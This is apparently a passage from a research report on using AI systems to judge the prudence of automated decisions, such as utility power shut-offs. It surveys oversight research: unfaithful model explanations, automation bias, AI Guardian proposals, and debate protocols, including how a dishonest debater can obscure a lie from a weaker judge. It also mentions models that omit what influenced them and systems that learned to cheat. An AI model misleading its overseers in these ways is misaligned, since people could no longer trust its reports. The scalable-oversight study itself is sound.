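If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, the score is the gain divided by the largest possible gain, 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about how they decided. These explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A judge should therefore use the acting system's own account as well as an outsider's reconstruction.

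But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

People also give reasons that don't reflect how they decided. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A reviewer can run a machine again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a bail hearing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this on small open models that chose between possible answers to quiz questions, using a short profile of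 each answer. The models' stated reason for rejecting an answer was often that its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. When the stated reason named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact about 32% of the time.

When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option was a missing fact, and the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. If the stated reason had mattered, adding the fact should have changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. It did in one set of three models. In cases where only one of the two additions made the model switch to the rejected option, that addition was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. The effect was not statistically significant in a second set of models, or in the first set when there were six options instead of four. It is best to treat stated reasons as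 possible explanations, which a reviewer can test if someone has preserved the system.

Long reasoning may also make a model seem to have deliberated more than it did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. If so, a written chain of thought may reveal more about how a model did a hard engineering calculation than about how it made a quick choice between two options.

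### How well people supervise algorithms

Reviewers who cannot follow a system's reasoning may be tempted to trust its output. Psychologists call this automation bias, and some of the clearest measurements of it come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures do not show how often the bias causes mistakes in practice.

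Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's, after statistical adjustment.

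People defer more to an AI when its output is hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that deference increases as an output becomes harder to verify. It adds that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A system with thousands of inputs is very hard to check independently, so people reviewing one may be especially likely to defer to it.

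Other studies find that people are too sceptical of AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with one from the general public. The two samples followed incorrect AI advice only 9.0% and 3.9% of the time, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In a real-world trial of a medical chatbot, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

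Judges, too, often overrule algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found somewhat less imprisonment where courts used such tools (an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 means no difference) and slightly less reoffending (0.85). However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

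The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants on nine factors, followed those recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

Someone who often overrules an algorithm is therefore not necessarily supervising it well, which requires overruling it when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant details that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Bail decisions are also relatively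 easy for people to review, since a judge can read all nine of the algorithm's factors in a minute.

Reviewing a decision after the event brings a different bias, hindsight bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found it in jurors and professional judges. A reviewer who knows that the fire happened may find it hard to set that knowledge aside.

Governments have nevertheless relied on human supervisors for years. Green (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are unable to do what most of the policies require. He argued that the policies also let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. Tschider similarly argues that companies can use the person in the loop to avoid liability. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and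 show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then review and approve the plan. His advice has had limited effect in the United States, where a person in the loop is quickly becoming policymakers' default answer, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

Better tools may make human supervisors more effective. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the model's recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each case that showed how three other AI models rated the recommendation's accuracy. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial does not separate the effects of the traffic light and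 the accuracy figure, but it suggests that people can supervise an AI better when other AIs flag recommendations that may be wrong.

### What a random sample can find

People can learn about a system without checking every decision by reviewing a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the system's decisions are faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions contains no faults is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. So a reviewer who finds no faults in 300 random decisions can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. At five minutes per decision, the review takes one person 25 hours, or just over three working days.

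A fault rate of 1% means 10,000 faults in a million decisions. If *n* reviews find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many reviews. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions are faulty takes about 30,000 reviews without a fault. Showing that fewer than 1 in a million are faulty takes about three million, or 250,000 hours of work at five minutes per review.

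Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare disasters. Suppose that 10 of a million decisions to leave a line live were dangerous enough to start a major fire. A sample of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer would almost certainly report a clean result, and the 1% limit would be correct but wouldn't help protect people living near the line.

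The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. Manheim and Homewood point out that people who review past events often miss mistakes, sometimes because they do not understand the system well enough. If reviewers notice half of the faults, 300 clean reviews show only that the fault rate is below about 2%.

A utility can improve its odds of catching a bad decision by sampling unevenly. It could review every decision made in high wind and only a few from calm days, or concentrate on cases where the system was close to choosing the other option. This works for dangers that somebody has thought of. It would probably miss a fault that appears only when, say, two particular sensors fail on a mild afternoon.

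### Models built to be understood

A developer can build a system that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score like the Public Safety Assessment, instead of trying to explain an opaque one. A reviewer can then recalculate the result by hand and argue about whether each factor deserves its weight. Another computer can check a million such calculations without any judgement. People would still have to examine whether the rule itself is sensible, but only once per version.

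A simple model may predict crime almost as accurately as a complex one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning outperforms older statistical methods at this task. They suggest that this is because the inputs, such as age and criminal record, are few and simple, so there may be few complicated patterns for a more powerful model to find. Machine learning improves most on older methods when it works with images, sound and text. A bail court might therefore lose very little accuracy by insisting on a model people can understand, but a utility that wants to spot smoke in pictures from 600 cameras has no comparably good set of simple rules.

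The power company could still divide the task. Opaque models could forecast the wind and estimate the risk of fire, and a published rule could use those estimates to determine when to cut the power, such as whenever the expected cost of a fire exceeds the cost of an outage. A person could check the rule in minutes, and engineers could compare thousands of past wind forecasts with the weather that followed. The fire estimates would be much harder to test because power lines start so few fires.

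## Who has proposed that machines judge machines?

When people cannot check an opaque system and no simpler model can replace it, a second AI system might do the checking. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed this in two 2016 articles. They made the case to lawyers in *Keeping AI Legal* and, in the shorter *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, urged computer scientists to start work on such systems, which they called "AI Guardians". Other writers have suggested different roles for machines, from investigating their own errors to checking human judges.

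### The argument for AI Guardians

The Etzionis begin with three properties of "smart instruments" such as driverless cars. These machines make many decisions on their own, and people cannot follow the steps behind those decisions. The machines also keep learning after their release, so they may stray from their programmers' guidelines. A driverless car might learn that other cars often speed and start speeding too.

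These properties make the usual ways of enforcing the law less effective. When a policeman in California stopped a Google car for driving too slowly, it was unclear whether he could have cited the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the car's computer. Testing a car before it goes on sale is of limited use if its guidance system later changes. The Etzionis conclude that auditors, inspectors and police need AI programs to examine AI programs, and that the law needs these tools much more than it needs new rules.

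They expect guardians to take a tiny fraction of the time and money that human reviewers would need. They also think guardians would be less likely to violate privacy or intellectual property, because guardians have no interests of their own. For example, a guardian could examine the secret code of a tool like COMPAS without any competitor seeing it. However, the guardian's supplier might have interests and could build them into the product.

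The premise about constant change does not apply to the many systems that change only when their developer issues an update. A regulator could test each version of these systems before its release. Opacity is harder to deal with, but a program that people cannot understand may also be opaque to another program. The Etzionis describe what guardians should find out but say little about how. Their research agenda includes turning laws and values into formal rules, and training machines on legal and ethical dilemmas labelled with the desired outcomes. Neither would necessarily reveal why an opaque system made a particular decision.

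The two articles also differ on how capable a guardian must be. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* compares it to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects. *Keeping AI Legal* predicts that guardians will need more intelligence as the systems they oversee improve. Both could be right, depending on the task. A device that enforces a speed limit needs only the car's speed and the limit, but one that assesses whether a shut-off system properly weighed the risk of fire has to analyze weather, vegetation and the electrical grid.

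### The bank and its lending program

The Etzionis' main example is an imaginary lawsuit against a bank that has for three years used an AI program to grant or refuse loans. The plaintiffs show that the program refused Black applicants whose credit scores were at least as good as those of white applicants it approved. The bank replies that when it chose the program, it required the software not to use race or any stand-in for race, such as a zip code.

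The court finds that the program discriminated, but it still has to decide who was responsible and whether they meant to do it, because the law generally punishes deliberate offences more harshly. The bank may be lying, and may have told the programmers to use race. Or the program may have learned from the data that race was an efficient substitute for factors such as class, education and geography. The Etzionis think an expert witness could not settle the question, because nobody can tell from reading the program what the programmers chose and what it learned, and the program keeps no record of its steps. They would have the court use another AI to examine the program.

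The court may need less help than the Etzionis suggest. The plaintiffs proved discrimination without AI, by comparing credit scores. The best evidence of the bank's intentions would probably be its contract, its emails and the programmers' testimony, and courts already know how to examine those. The court still lacks an explanation of how the program came to treat the applicants differently. A second AI could submit thousands of invented applications, changing one detail at a time, to find which details lower an applicant's chances. It could also retrain the program without certain data and see whether the bias disappears. Both tests would require someone to have kept the program and its training data.

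The lawsuit is about discrimination and intent, so it does not directly test whether the bank was prudent. To assess prudence, a judge would also need to consider what the bank could have known. Even if nobody intended the bias, a careful bank might have noticed the pattern of refusals long before three years had passed.

### Which guardian would judge?

The Etzionis assign different kinds of oversight to different guardians. One of these, the interrogator, finds out why something happened. If one manufacturer's drones keep crashing, it would find out whether the cause was sabotage, a design flaw or the AI that flies them. If a bank's program calls in a cancer patient's loan, the interrogator would determine whether the program used illegally obtained medical records or inferred the illness from purchases such as a wig and vitamin supplements. The Etzionis wrote that making such inferences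 from purchases was legal at the time.

An auditor looks for problems such as financial software that steers customers towards products its developers have a stake in. Hospitals might also want an AI to audit the software that helps choose treatments in intensive care. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* cites the ethicist Wendell Wallach's warning that doctors may find it very difficult to go against such software's advice, particularly where patients often sue.

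A monitor in a driverless car would keep checking the speed limit and the distance to other vehicles, even with no passenger on board. An inspector reviews cybersecurity programs and follows up on how an organisation responds to unauthorised access.

An enforcer can act on what it finds. If hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer warns the contractor to improve its defences. If the contractor ignores the warnings, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance.

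The interrogator is the closest to an AI judge, because it investigates a particular event and reaches a finding, but that finding concerns causes. It might report that a power line stayed live because the shut-off system ignored one weather station, without assessing whether a competent system would have done the same. The enforcer has some of a judge's power, since losing clearance could ruin a contractor, but the Etzionis do not describe a hearing at which the contractor could respond. Most guardians would hold systems to the law or to their programmers' guidelines, but a shut-off system could satisfy both and still act imprudently if the guidelines were poor.

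The Etzionis want people to have ultimate control but would allow a guardian to overrule someone in the moment. If a passenger took over a driverless car and drove dangerously, the guardian could pull the car over. People could always switch off both the car and its guardian. The Etzionis admit that they have no new answer to the question of who guards the guardians. A utility that an AI judge had wrongly found careless would also need a way to appeal, since an off-switch would be little help to it.

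### Chesterman on machines that regulate themselves

In his 2023 exchange with colleagues, Simon Chesterman first considers whether AI could apply the law in general. Programmers can turn a clear rule, such as a speed limit, into code, but they cannot do this with negligence, which depends on human experience and ideas of reasonableness. A programmer who tried would be interpreting the law in place of the judge. The other approach is to treat past cases as data and predict what a court would do. Chesterman objects that this replaces making a decision with predicting one, and compares it to forecasting the weather.

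Chesterman is more optimistic about using AI to regulate AI. One method is "regulation by design", or building legal requirements into a system. An automated vehicle should comply with traffic law, for instance, and a lending algorithm should not discriminate by sex or race. He would also require AI systems to identify themselves as AI, be traceable to a responsible owner, operator or manufacturer, and keep at least a basic record of how they make decisions. He doesn't think built-in rules can solve every problem. For example, the law would forbid companies from making robots that could murder people, rather than command the robots not to.

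His second method is "regulation by debugging", in which people use a system's records to find out why it failed and then correct it. The manufacturer might do this under market pressure, or a regulator or court could order it. A human driver's answer about whether she ran a red light may be unreliable, but a proper log should settle the matter. Chesterman expects debugging to cost far less than conventional enforcement, provided the correction does not introduce new errors.

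The third possibility is self-investigation. Regulators usually carry out periodic checks or wait for someone to report a problem. Chesterman suggests that an AI system with clear instructions could instead report on its own compliance and examine its own conduct for bias, more candidly than a person would. It could also test for bias by running simulations with slight variations.

Self-investigation is the least convincing of the three. A log can show when a shut-off system opened a switch, but the experiments on planted hints showed that AI models often leave out what influenced their answers. Chesterman himself cites AI systems that learned to cheat. Even an honest system would probably repeat its own mistakes. If it underestimated the risk of fire when it left a line live, it would probably underestimate it again when it reviewed the decision. This is an extreme form of shared error,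 a mistake that the acting system and its judge both make. A separate judge with different data and training might avoid it.

Chesterman compares self-regulation by AI to self-regulation by an industry. Such self-regulation can help establish standards and good practice, but he thinks a machine would lack the legitimacy to make the final decision, even if it were more consistent than a human judge. He also points out that if the law bans machines from performing certain government functions, it cannot rely on those machines to enforce the ban.

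### Evidence for the court and plain cases

In a reply to Chesterman, Bennett Moses explains how machines that regulate machines could provide evidence at a trial while a human judge still decides what it proves. Suppose a legislature requires carmakers to program their cars to obey traffic law, record incidents and fix faults promptly. After a crash, a court could treat the lack of such programming as evidence that the car was defective. The car's log might also show that a human driver had not been watching the road.

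A computer could decide the case if liability depended only on such requirements. The manufacturer would submit its code for recording data, every version of its software, a database of incident logs and a formal proof that the software complied. Legislators would have decided in advance what conduct is acceptable, and the computer would check whether the manufacturer had met their conditions. Such a test could not detect a kind of careless decision that the legislators had not foreseen.

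Pagallo, an Italian professor of jurisprudence, agrees with Chesterman that people should keep control of the legal process, but rejects the assumption that a person must always exercise the final discretion. He notes that people also decide many things almost automatically. He borrows the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between plain cases, where people generally agree on how the law applies, and hard cases, where they disagree about the meaning of a legal text, the reasoning or the values at stake.

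Pagallo would let a machine make the final decision in plain cases, which he thinks are common in tax, banking, immigration and traffic law. Anyone who believed something had gone wrong could ask for a person to intervene. People would decide the hard cases, because these require a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. People would also decide which cases are plain.

Suppose the shut-off system has an instruction to cut the power whenever a sensor measures gusts above 60 miles an hour. It is usually easy to tell whether the system obeyed, but hard to judge whether it should have cut the power at 50, when some customers depended on electric medical equipment.

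Sorting the cases would be difficult at scale. If a person had to classify each of the system's 288,000 daily decisions, the AI judge would save little work. People could define categories of plain cases in advance, but some hard cases would look plain. For example, a faulty sensor might read too low, so that the log showed no gusts above 60. The system would have obeyed its instruction, and the dispute would be about whether it should have detected the fault.

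### Algorithms inside the law

In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (2022), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, consider making algorithms part of the law itself. One example is a law against money laundering that specifies a learning algorithm for banks. A bank that used it would be protected from liability, and the regulator could have the algorithm updated to recognise new kinds of crime. Another is a pollution standard that recalculates its own targets as companies and their customers change their behaviour.

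These algorithms would regulate people and companies rather than judge other machines. Cuéllar and Huq also set aside the common law, which judges develop case by case and which is the source of much of the law of negligence. However, their proposal could give an AI judge a more precise standard to apply. Training an algorithm often requires a "cost function", a formula that sets the penalty for each error. To write one, legislators have to state explicitly what their goals are and how they trade them off. For power shut-offs, they might have to say how large an outage they would accept to avoid a given risk of fire.

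A standard that keeps learning would make hindsight harder to avoid. After a wildfire, the algorithm might become stricter, and a judge who applied the new version would hold the utility to a rule that did not exist when it acted. Someone would therefore have to keep old versions of both the standard and the acting system.

Cuéllar and Huq argue that such a law still relies on human judgement, but moves it to the design stage, where engineers may know little about the people the algorithm will affect. They suggest translating the algorithm's standard into ordinary language and auditing it regularly for bias, with the law lapsing if it fails. They also imagine a federal agency that would test digital tools and receive complaints from the public. The British judge Lord Sales has proposed a similar commission on algorithms.

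In The Regulatory Review's *Robot Regulators Could Eliminate Human Error* (2016), the law professor Cary Coglianese wrote that a computer might one day impose regulatory fines in place of a human inspector or judge. Coglianese would welcome this if it improved accuracy, removed bias and saved money. People would still choose the values that the machine applied and could switch it off. Government would need enough in-house expertise to understand the machine, which an agency might lack if it bought the system from a supplier.

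### A machine that checks the judge

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026), a researcher at Oxford, proposes having a machine check a human judge rather than the reverse. Caputo sees the two as closely similar, because a judge extends the patterns in past rulings to a new case and an AI model extends the patterns in its training data to a new request. Judges can use legal reasoning to disguise their own policy preferences, and Caputo thinks a model could make this harder.

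In one version of the proposal, the public first agrees on principles of legal reasoning, without knowing which outcomes those principles will favour. A model then learns from the cases the judge relied on and from related areas of law. It assesses whether the judge's decision and reasoning follow plausibly from those precedents.

Another version looks for a pattern in the outcomes. A language model converts past cases into numbers, and a classification algorithm learns which ones ended in a finding of liability. When a judge decides a new case, the algorithm checks whether the result fits that pattern. This resembles the Chinese systems that warn when a proposed outcome is unusual.

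An unusual ruling may still be right. Caputo notes that the model would have to allow for changes in the law, such as the American Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* to replace its earlier test for restricting dangerous speech. A program that checked only for consistency might have flagged that decision as a mistake. Caputo also discusses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so someone has to decide which similarities matter. The version that examines the judge's reasoning at least addresses this problem, whereas the classifier could learn to rely on a legally irrelevant similarity.

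The same methods could check an acting system's decision, but there would be few precedents to learn from. Chesterman reports that an early Chinese effort to train computers on murder cases stalled because there were too few cases and their facts varied too much. Rulings on whether an automated decision was prudent are much rarer than murder cases, so an AI judge might have to learn from rulings about people, which would bring back the problem of choosing a comparator.

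Caputo describes letting the model decide cases itself as the "obvious final stage", but suggests there may be reasons to keep human judges, such as representation.

### How the proposals compare

These writers also use different names for their machines. The Etzionis write about guardians, Chesterman about robot judges and Caputo about an evaluator model.

| Proposal | What the machine examines | Standard | Force | Who has the last word |
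|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni and Etzioni | Other AI systems | The law and programmers' guidelines | Mostly findings and warnings, but an enforcer can suspend a clearance | People, who can switch the guardian off |
| Chesterman | Its own compliance and errors | Legal rules and policies | Reports that lead to corrections | Politically accountable people |
| Pagallo | Plain legal cases | Settled law | A binding decision | People, if someone asks them to intervene |
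| Cuéllar and Huq | The conduct of people and companies | An algorithm written into law | Legally binding | Legislators and courts |
| Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review | Breaches of regulations | Rules and values that people choose | A fine | People, who can switch the machine off |
| Caputo | A human judge's ruling | Precedent and publicly agreed principles | A check on the judge's discretion | The human judge, at least at first |

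None of these writers proposes letting a machine make a binding ruling on whether another machine's decision was prudent. Where they would give a machine binding power, they mostly expect people to set the standard first. Under this model, an AI judge could rule that the shut-off system had broken a fixed limit. If the dispute was about whether a competent system would have cut the power at 12:30, the AI judge could investigate and recommend a finding, but a person would decide.

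## How would an AI judge reach a finding?

The proposals for AI judges include little about procedure, but most of the steps already exist in some form. Courts have rules for digital evidence, utilities replay their power shut-offs in simulation, and AI researchers have studied how a weak judge can test the claims of a stronger system. An AI judge assessing whether a decision was prudent would have to combine these methods and disregard what happened after the decision.

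Suppose the automated shut-off system cuts the power to a line on a windy afternoon. No fire starts, the outage costs customers $2.5 million, and one of them complains that the shut-off was careless. If the line had stayed live and started a fire, the damage would have been $500 million. Cutting the power was therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fire was above 2.5/500, or 0.5%, and the system had estimated that chance at 0.8%.

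### Securing the record

The judge first needs the decision record. In March 2026 the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, told utilities to explain how they use AI. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* recommends that utilities keep a tamper-proof audit trail, a log of the inputs behind each output, and a record of every model update. It argues that regulators do not need to see a model's architecture or training data. But a log cannot show what the system would have done with different inputs, so the judge also needs a working copy, which it could run in a sealed environment.

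Courts already reject digital evidence that lacks context. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes a Bulgarian election dispute in which the Constitutional Court accepted official data that it could verify but rejected fragments of flash memory without the matching protocols. In another case, a Sofia court combined log files, text messages and the timing of a bank customer's actions to assess how careless the customer, a phishing victim, had been. A judge of prudence would need a similar timeline of the machine's actions.

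A record may be incomplete, or somebody may have altered it. The simplest test is to run the preserved system on the stored inputs. If it doesn't return 0.8%, either the inputs or the preserved system is wrong. The judge can also compare the utility's weather readings with copies held outside the company. According to a presentation by Strenfel, PG&E's senior director of meteorology, the company sends its weather stations' data to public archives.

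### Fixing what was knowable

Next, the judge sorts the evidence by time. Each reading needs two timestamps, one for when the instrument took it and one for when it reached the system. If a station measured a gust at 12:20 but the system received the reading at 12:40, the reading could not have influenced a decision at 12:30.

Evidence from after the decision can favour either side. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) covers a shut-off that the company approved at 05:40 on 17 May. Patrols later found three cases of wind damage and a balloon caught on a line. A judge of prudence would have to ignore this evidence because of the bar on hindsight, even though it makes the shut-off look wise.

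Knowledge of the outcome could still affect the assessment. An archive may have corrected its weather data after a fire, or a language model's training data may include reports of the fire. One test is to give the judge three versions of the same record, one that ends with a fire, one that ends without a fire, and one with the ending removed. If the findings differ, hindsight has influenced them.

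The judge also needs a list of facts that the system lacked but should have had. People could set rules for this in advance, for example by requiring a shut-off system to use every working weather station within ten miles.

### Re-estimating the risk

The judge then makes its own estimate from that information alone. PG&E multiplies the chance that the weather causes an outage by the chance that the outage starts a fire, and combines the result with the chance that the fire becomes large or catastrophic. In the invented case, the acting system might have estimated these chances at 20%, 10% and 40%, which gives 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.8%.

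The judge runs several credible models on the same data. They all give 20% for the first number, but 8% to 10% for the second and 25% to 45% for the third. The judge's estimate is therefore between 0.4% and 0.9%. Breaking the estimate into parts also shows that most of the uncertainty is about how a fire would spread.

A range is better than a single number because competent experts may choose different models. *Wildfire Risk Metric Impact on Public Safety Power Shutoff Cost Savings* (2024) reports that a common index of how easily land burns tracks observed ignition probabilities less closely than a measure of large-fire probability does. Planning power shut-offs with the large-fire measure reduced both expected and worst-case costs in tests on new data. If the acting system and the judge used different measures, they could disagree even if both were careful. If the judge used both, its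 estimates might fall into two clusters, one for each measure.

PG&E bases its wildfire risk score on eight hours of simulated fire, and warns that this can significantly understate the risk. Its lead meteorologist may therefore recommend shutting off power even when the company's calculation favors leaving it on. An AI judge that repeated the eight-hour simulation would repeat any understatement, so it should also run a longer one and see whether the estimate rises.

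PG&E's *Why We Do PSPS* (2023) describes a different kind of replay. After each shut-off, meteorologists simulate fires at the places where patrols found damage, using the weather at the time. For a shut-off in August 2023, they simulated a 4,700-acre fire in an area with 86 buildings. Strenfel acknowledges that nobody knows whether the damage would have started a fire, and the simulation leaves out firefighting.

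This replay estimates what the shut-off achieved, using facts that nobody had at the time of the decision. To test whether the decision was prudent, a judge would instead simulate fires at many points along the line, using only the forecasts available beforehand.

### Comparators and altered inputs

The judge also gives the same inputs to other decision makers, which might include an earlier version of the system, a rival supplier's product and a simple published rule. If most competent comparators would also have cut the power, that supports a finding of prudence. PNNL, an American national laboratory, counts 92 utilities that document their shut-off protocols, but it knows of only about 13 that have used them in a real event.

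Some comparators would be unfair. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) points out that many research models for planning power shut-offs assume perfect foresight of where fires will start, and that others assume planners know the exact probabilities. Almost any real system would perform badly compared with these models. The judge can screen them out by checking whether each comparator uses information that was unavailable at the time of the decision.

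Comparators may also agree because they share a component. PG&E says that California's fire service, the CPUC and other utilities also use Technosylva's fire-spread model. Agreement among systems built on that model would be weak evidence that the model is right.

To find out what the decision depended on, the judge changes the inputs and runs the acting system again. It might reduce the forecast gusts from 55 to 45 miles an hour, or make the vegetation wetter. If the weaker gusts lower the fire estimate from 0.8% to 0.3% and the wetter vegetation barely affects it, the decision depended mainly on wind. The judge can also change something irrelevant, such as the line's identification number, to check that the estimate stays the same.

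An AI judge that makes only small changes to a system's inputs can miss an important factor. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that the risk of ignition can jump sharply at certain levels of power flow. If the judge tested only values below the jump, it might conclude that power flow was unimportant. It should therefore test a wide range of values and change some inputs together. The combinations have to be physically possible, because a system may respond strangely to weather that could never occur.

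### Hearing both sides

The utility and the customer should both be able to challenge the judge's analysis. One way to do this is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to train AI on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. In their zero-sum game, each debater gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things.

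In the power-line case, the utility's debater might argue that the shut-off was prudent because the forecast included gusts of 55 miles an hour. Its opponent might reply that the forecast was six hours old. If the first debater then cited a live reading from 12:25, the judge would only have to look up that reading. Each reply narrows the dispute, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole record.

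Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P.

With one adviser, the judge can handle problems in NP. Solutions to these problems, such as a completed large sudoku, may be hard to find but are easy to check. The adviser looks for an answer *x* to a question *q* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, which means that the judge accepts the answer.

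A second, opposed adviser can look for a reply *y* that exposes a flaw in *x*. The first adviser now wins only if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is some *x* that the judge accepts whatever *y* the opponent offers. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and computer scientists believe it is much larger.

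Counting prime numbers shows why a second adviser helps. Suppose one adviser says how many primes there are below a million and must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and the other adviser picks a false one. She then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

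The result assumes optimal play, in which both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible argument. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy. In practice, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

A dispute about prudence would be difficult to settle by debate. The case for a shut-off usually combines several weak signs, such as dry grass, low humidity and gusts, while a debate follows one line of argument. A debater might win by finding a flaw in one sign even if the others were enough to justify the shut-off. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

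Irving and colleagues also let both debaters argue for the same answer if both believe it. A utility's AI, however, would normally have to defend the utility, so it would sometimes have to argue for something false. Debate also cannot make up for missing evidence. Irving and colleagues note that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody can reveal the coin. They would reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it could show that its ignorance was justified.

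### Later versions of debate

With real computers, a dishonest debater can exploit its opponent's limited time by breaking an easy question into many hard sub-claims, at least one of which is false. The honest debater may know that there is a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, limits both debaters to polynomial time and proves that they can then verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant amount of human judgement. However, the computation needs a written record of manageable length that people could check. Such a record might exist for a shut-off system's arithmetic but not for a neural network's reasons for expecting a fire.

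In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater breaks the question into sub-claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the exact mistake. The first debater can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The method is useful only if there is an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

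*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lets a debater object when an argument is too fragile. Its example concerns published papers, but the same reasoning applies equally well to weather stations. Suppose both sides agree that a shut-off is justified if most of 99 stations recorded dangerous wind, and the utility's debater claims that 66 did. If the true number is 49 or fewer, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false one. Checking ten raises the chance of finding at least one to about 96%.

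If the utility's debater claims only 50 of the 99 readings, a single false one could reverse the result, so the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the opponent can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to such an error, and the utility's debater then loses. Li and colleagues prove that under these rules honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

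The amount of work still grows when sub-claims have sub-claims of their own. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of three levels, one run of the debate catches a lie 1 time in 64, and it takes about 190 runs to be 95% sure of catching it. Checking everything could mean examining almost a million claims.

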